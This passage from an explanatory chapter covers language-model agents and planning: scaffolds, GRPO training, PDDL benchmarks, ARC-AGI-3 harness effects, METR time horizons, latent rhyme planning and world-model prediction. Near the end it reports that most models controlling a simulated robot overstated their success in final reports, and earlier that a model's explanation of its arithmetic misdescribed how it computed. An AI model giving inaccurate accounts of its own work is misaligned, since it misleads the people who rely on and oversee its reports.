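It also allows a robot to learn from failure. If the robot pulls too hard and knocks over the cup, copying that pull would be a mistake, but the video still shows what such a pull does. Zhu and colleagues let Juno practise in a new setting, updated its world model with all the attempts, and then updated its policy with only the successful ones. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 68.5% to 72.7%. On a real arm, successes out of 20 attempts rose from 8 to 13 with noisy images and from 11 to 14 with changing light. With so few attempts, the gains on the real arm could be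 due to chance.

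## Language models that plan and act

RT-2 acts by writing tokens that stand for movements. A language model can also act through ordinary text if another program carries out the commands it writes. Such systems, called agents, now write software, operate web browsers and play unfamiliar games.

### The tool-use loop

Engineers call the program around the model a scaffold or harness. It gives the model tools and manages the interaction, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the research organisation METR tracks how difficult a task AI systems can complete. Suppose the task is to put a cup on the table in a text simulation of a kitchen.

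1. The scaffold gives the model an input containing the goal, the available commands and a description of what is visible.
2. The model writes a reply one token at a time, by next-token prediction.
3. The scaffold looks in the reply for a command in an agreed format, such as "open drawer 1", and passes it to the simulator. The rest of the reply has no effect on the kitchen.
4. The simulator returns a sentence saying that the drawer is open and contains a cup, and the scaffold adds that sentence to the input.
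5. The model runs again on the longer input. The cycle continues until the model outputs a command that ends the task or the scaffold reaches a limit.

The model is therefore a policy, and its state is the input text. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) defines the state as text containing the goal, the five most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and the available actions or objects. The network's weights don't change during the loop, so new information about this kitchen is kept only in the text. If the scaffold deletes the sentence about the cup, the model has to open the drawer again.

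### What next-token training supplies and what practice adds

Web text includes manuals and records of commands with their outputs, so a next-token predictor trained on it can already produce sensible commands and roughly predict what usually follows them. Without this, learning by trial and error would be hopeless, because a network picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given five-token command about once in $10^{25}$ tries.

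But next-token training copies text the way behaviour cloning copies actions, so its loss doesn't depend on whether the cup reaches the table. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *PlanningBench* (2026) generates planning problems of this kind and uses them to test and train models.

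Suppose the model attempts the cup task eight times and succeeds twice. The checker gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with this average, where PPO would use a critic's estimate. Successes get a credit $A$ of +0.75 and failures −0.25. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards.) In its simplest form, the loss for one attempt is

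$$L = -A \sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where the sum covers the tokens that the model wrote, and leaves out the simulator's replies. With $A = 1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss, with the model's own tokens as the correct answers. A negative $A$ makes the tokens less likely. So the classification loss remains, but the checker decides which of the model's own attempts to copy and which to avoid. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing, which is another reason why it needs a good start from next-token training.

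The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate a field, provided that the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback about correctness.

### Comparing plans in writing

For inputs of the same length, a transformer does the same amount of computation per token. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Written-out reasoning gets around much of this limit, because the model can write as many tokens as the problem requires and use each intermediate result in the next step.

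A language model might be asked to put block A on block B when block C is on top of A and B is beside them. The model might write that it could pick up A, that this would fail because C is in the way, and that it should move C to the table first. This text contains a possible action, a predicted result and a revised plan, which are the elements of search. However, the model may not consider every option, and its predictions may be wrong.

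The steps a model writes may also misdescribe its computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model generated an explanation based on carrying the one, the method taught in school. Because that explanation came after the answer, the result is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before answering and then uses to reach the answer.

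### Planning puzzles with renamed objects

Researchers can test planning precisely with puzzles written in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. A program can check any proposed plan step by step. PlanBench, the best-known set of these tests for language models, includes block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early models performed near chance on standard puzzles and failed completely when the names of actions and objects did not indicate their meaning.

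Renaming doesn't change the puzzle itself. If "pick-up" requires a block to be "clear", the renamed version might have an action "xqv" that requires a block to be "mlt". A conventional planning program solves both versions in the same way. A language model has learned from ordinary text that you can't easily lift something with an object on top of it, and the word "clear" lets it use that knowledge. With "mlt", it has to look up the rule in the puzzle's description every time.

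Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later updated it with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. The models received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu and LAMA are conventional planners.

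| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The old conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds for puzzles like these. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training GPT-5 specifically for reasoning problems, although the two models presumably differ in other ways.

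The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The systems also had unequal resources. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors.

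*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition* takes the drop after renaming as confirmation that the progress comes from knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. That seems too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 14 tasks. Recognizing the disguised puzzles doesn't seem to explain this small loss. Its written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains, for example spotting Sokoban from the pattern of pushing boxes on a grid, but it lost just seven tasks in the four domains it never identified and a net seven in the other four. It also wrote much longer reasoning for renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. These results suggest that it can work from the formal rules when the names don't help, by reasoning at greater length.

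Other models still depend heavily on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed more and more of the predicates (words such as "clear" that describe a state) in block-stacking puzzles. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model produced more plans that were malformed or contained actions that weren't possible at that point, but it never refused to answer.

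### Games whose rules the player has to discover

Unlike PDDL puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 does not supply a perfect world model in the input. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with up to five keys, an undo command and the option of clicking on a cell. Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games, and included a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people could finish it.

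The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns only 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

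By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

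| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Keeping the earlier reasoning made far more difference than reasoning longer before each move. This may also explain why "none" did better than "low" on the Standard harness, because a model with no hidden reasoning has to do all its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

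OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect from turning on the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

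ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter result is at least as relevant to whether a system can discover rules and plan with them, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96.0% of levels.

Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, including which mechanism to extend, which to retract and in what order. In a separate test with a tool for running code, it wrote programs for each game, including search algorithms and models of how the game's state changes. In one maze with moving guards, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. A next-token predictor therefore wrote both an explicit world model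 and a planner. Sutton's objection that language models can predict only what a person would say is hard to apply here, because no person had described these games to the model.

The games are a limited test. They are deterministic, nothing changes until the player acts, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence. Developers can also train a model on games that resemble the public examples. The private games are deliberately different, which reduces this problem, but readers can't tell from a score alone how a model was prepared.

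### Long tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

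Longer tasks usually involve more steps, and errors could build up as they do in behaviour cloning. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish only 13% of 200-step tasks. A rising horizon therefore suggests that agents make fewer mistakes, recover from more of them, or both. METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this without foreseeing every problem, as long as it responds well to each one.

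The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and an agent's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

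The newest models exceed the range that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. In May 2026, along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Results near the limit also depend heavily on the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

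The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model can plan in visible reasoning and notes, but it might also plan within its features while it writes an ordinary sentence. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two requirements. Forward planning requires that features representing a later word cause the model to produce that word, while backward planning requires that the same features also change the words leading up to it.

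Anthropic researchers found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given a first line ending in "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

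Later studies agree that models prepare for rhymes but disagree about how. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a direction for a new rhyme to the features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They also asked each model to complete second lines that the models had written, with the first line and the final word removed. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have made that rhyme more likely.

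Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models, even large ones. The results may differ partly because Maar and colleagues mainly tested for a rhyming sound, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen did find backward planning in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". The model with 14 billion parameters usually did so, and it chose "an" less often when they removed the features for "accountant". The models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen use this to answer the objection that "an accountant" is effectively one long word, since the dog phrase is much harder to treat as a single unit.

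*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model may not use a plan that can be read from its features. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested, a probe could predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the features at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those features with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in the second line up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, because they kept referring back to the last word of the first line.

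All this is planning on a very small scale. The model chooses words that lead to a target ending, but the "world" it plans in is only its own next dozen words, and it doesn't have to predict how anything else will respond.

### Whether agents predict the results of their actions

An agent that plans well should know what its commands will do. *R-WoM* (2025) tested this for computer-use agents by showing models the current screen and an action, then having them pick the next screen from two candidates. They were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong candidate was the most similar screen from the same session, so this is a fair test of short-term prediction, though an easy one.

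*Qwen-AgentWorld* concludes that training its model to predict improved how it acted. In command-line tasks, the model often predicted the result of a command before issuing it and used the prediction to rule out bad approaches. Training raised the accuracy of these predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%, and task performance also improved. But both could have improved for another reason, such as more practice with the format of commands.

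Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, to predict the next observation in a text simulation of household tasks. One copy was rewarded for predictions that resembled the true next observation, a second for predictions that resembled a real observation from an unrelated moment, and a third according to a coin flip. None was rewarded for completing a task. After training, each copy attempted every task 64 times, choosing from a list of allowed commands.

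| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks solved at least once (%) | Steps with a failed command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 63.28 |
| True observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 19.35 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.27 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 19.50 |

The model trained on mismatched observations was much worse at predicting, but it kept nearly all of the improvement in success rate. Without the list of allowed commands, it succeeded in 14.52% of attempts, compared with 8.95% for the model trained on true observations.

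Judging by the last column, much of the gain seems to have come from avoiding commands that didn't work. The untrained model spent most of its steps on them, and all three kinds of training corrected this. The trained models also got stuck in loops less often and more often considered several actions before choosing. It isn't obvious why random rewards should do this, since on average they favour no particular behaviour. Accurate observations did help somewhat when the list was available, with 37.30% of attempts succeeding against 30.41% for the coin flip. The result may not hold for larger models, but it shows that better task performance after this kind of training isn't good evidence that better prediction caused it.

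One recorded attempt shows how an agent can succeed despite a wrong prediction. The task was to heat an apple and throw it away. The model trained on mismatched observations predicted that the microwave wouldn't work, because the apple was in its hand and not inside the microwave. It considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway, which heated the apple. An agent can succeed with poor predictions when trying an action takes only one step and does no damage.

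Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure, as it was for world models that got nearly every pixel right but planned badly. Suppose an agent opens a drawer by pulling it 95 times out of 100 and by prying it with a knife the other five. A model that always predicts an open, undamaged drawer could be 95% accurate but useless for choosing between pulling and prying. *Learning to Act with World Models* makes this point formally and says that predicted next states must preserve the differences between actions, including those the agent didn't take. Its method samples four possible actions, predicts the state after each, and uses a value function to pick the best.

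Success at software and grid games therefore doesn't establish that a model can predict physical events. A failed command usually produces an error message, and an agent can often undo it. A robot that knocks a glass off a shelf can't undo the mistake and may not even detect it. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot through tools, and compared each model's final report with the true state of the simulation. All the models reliably completed the simpler of two tasks. Overall, however, every model except Claude, which failed no trials, overestimated its success. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial.
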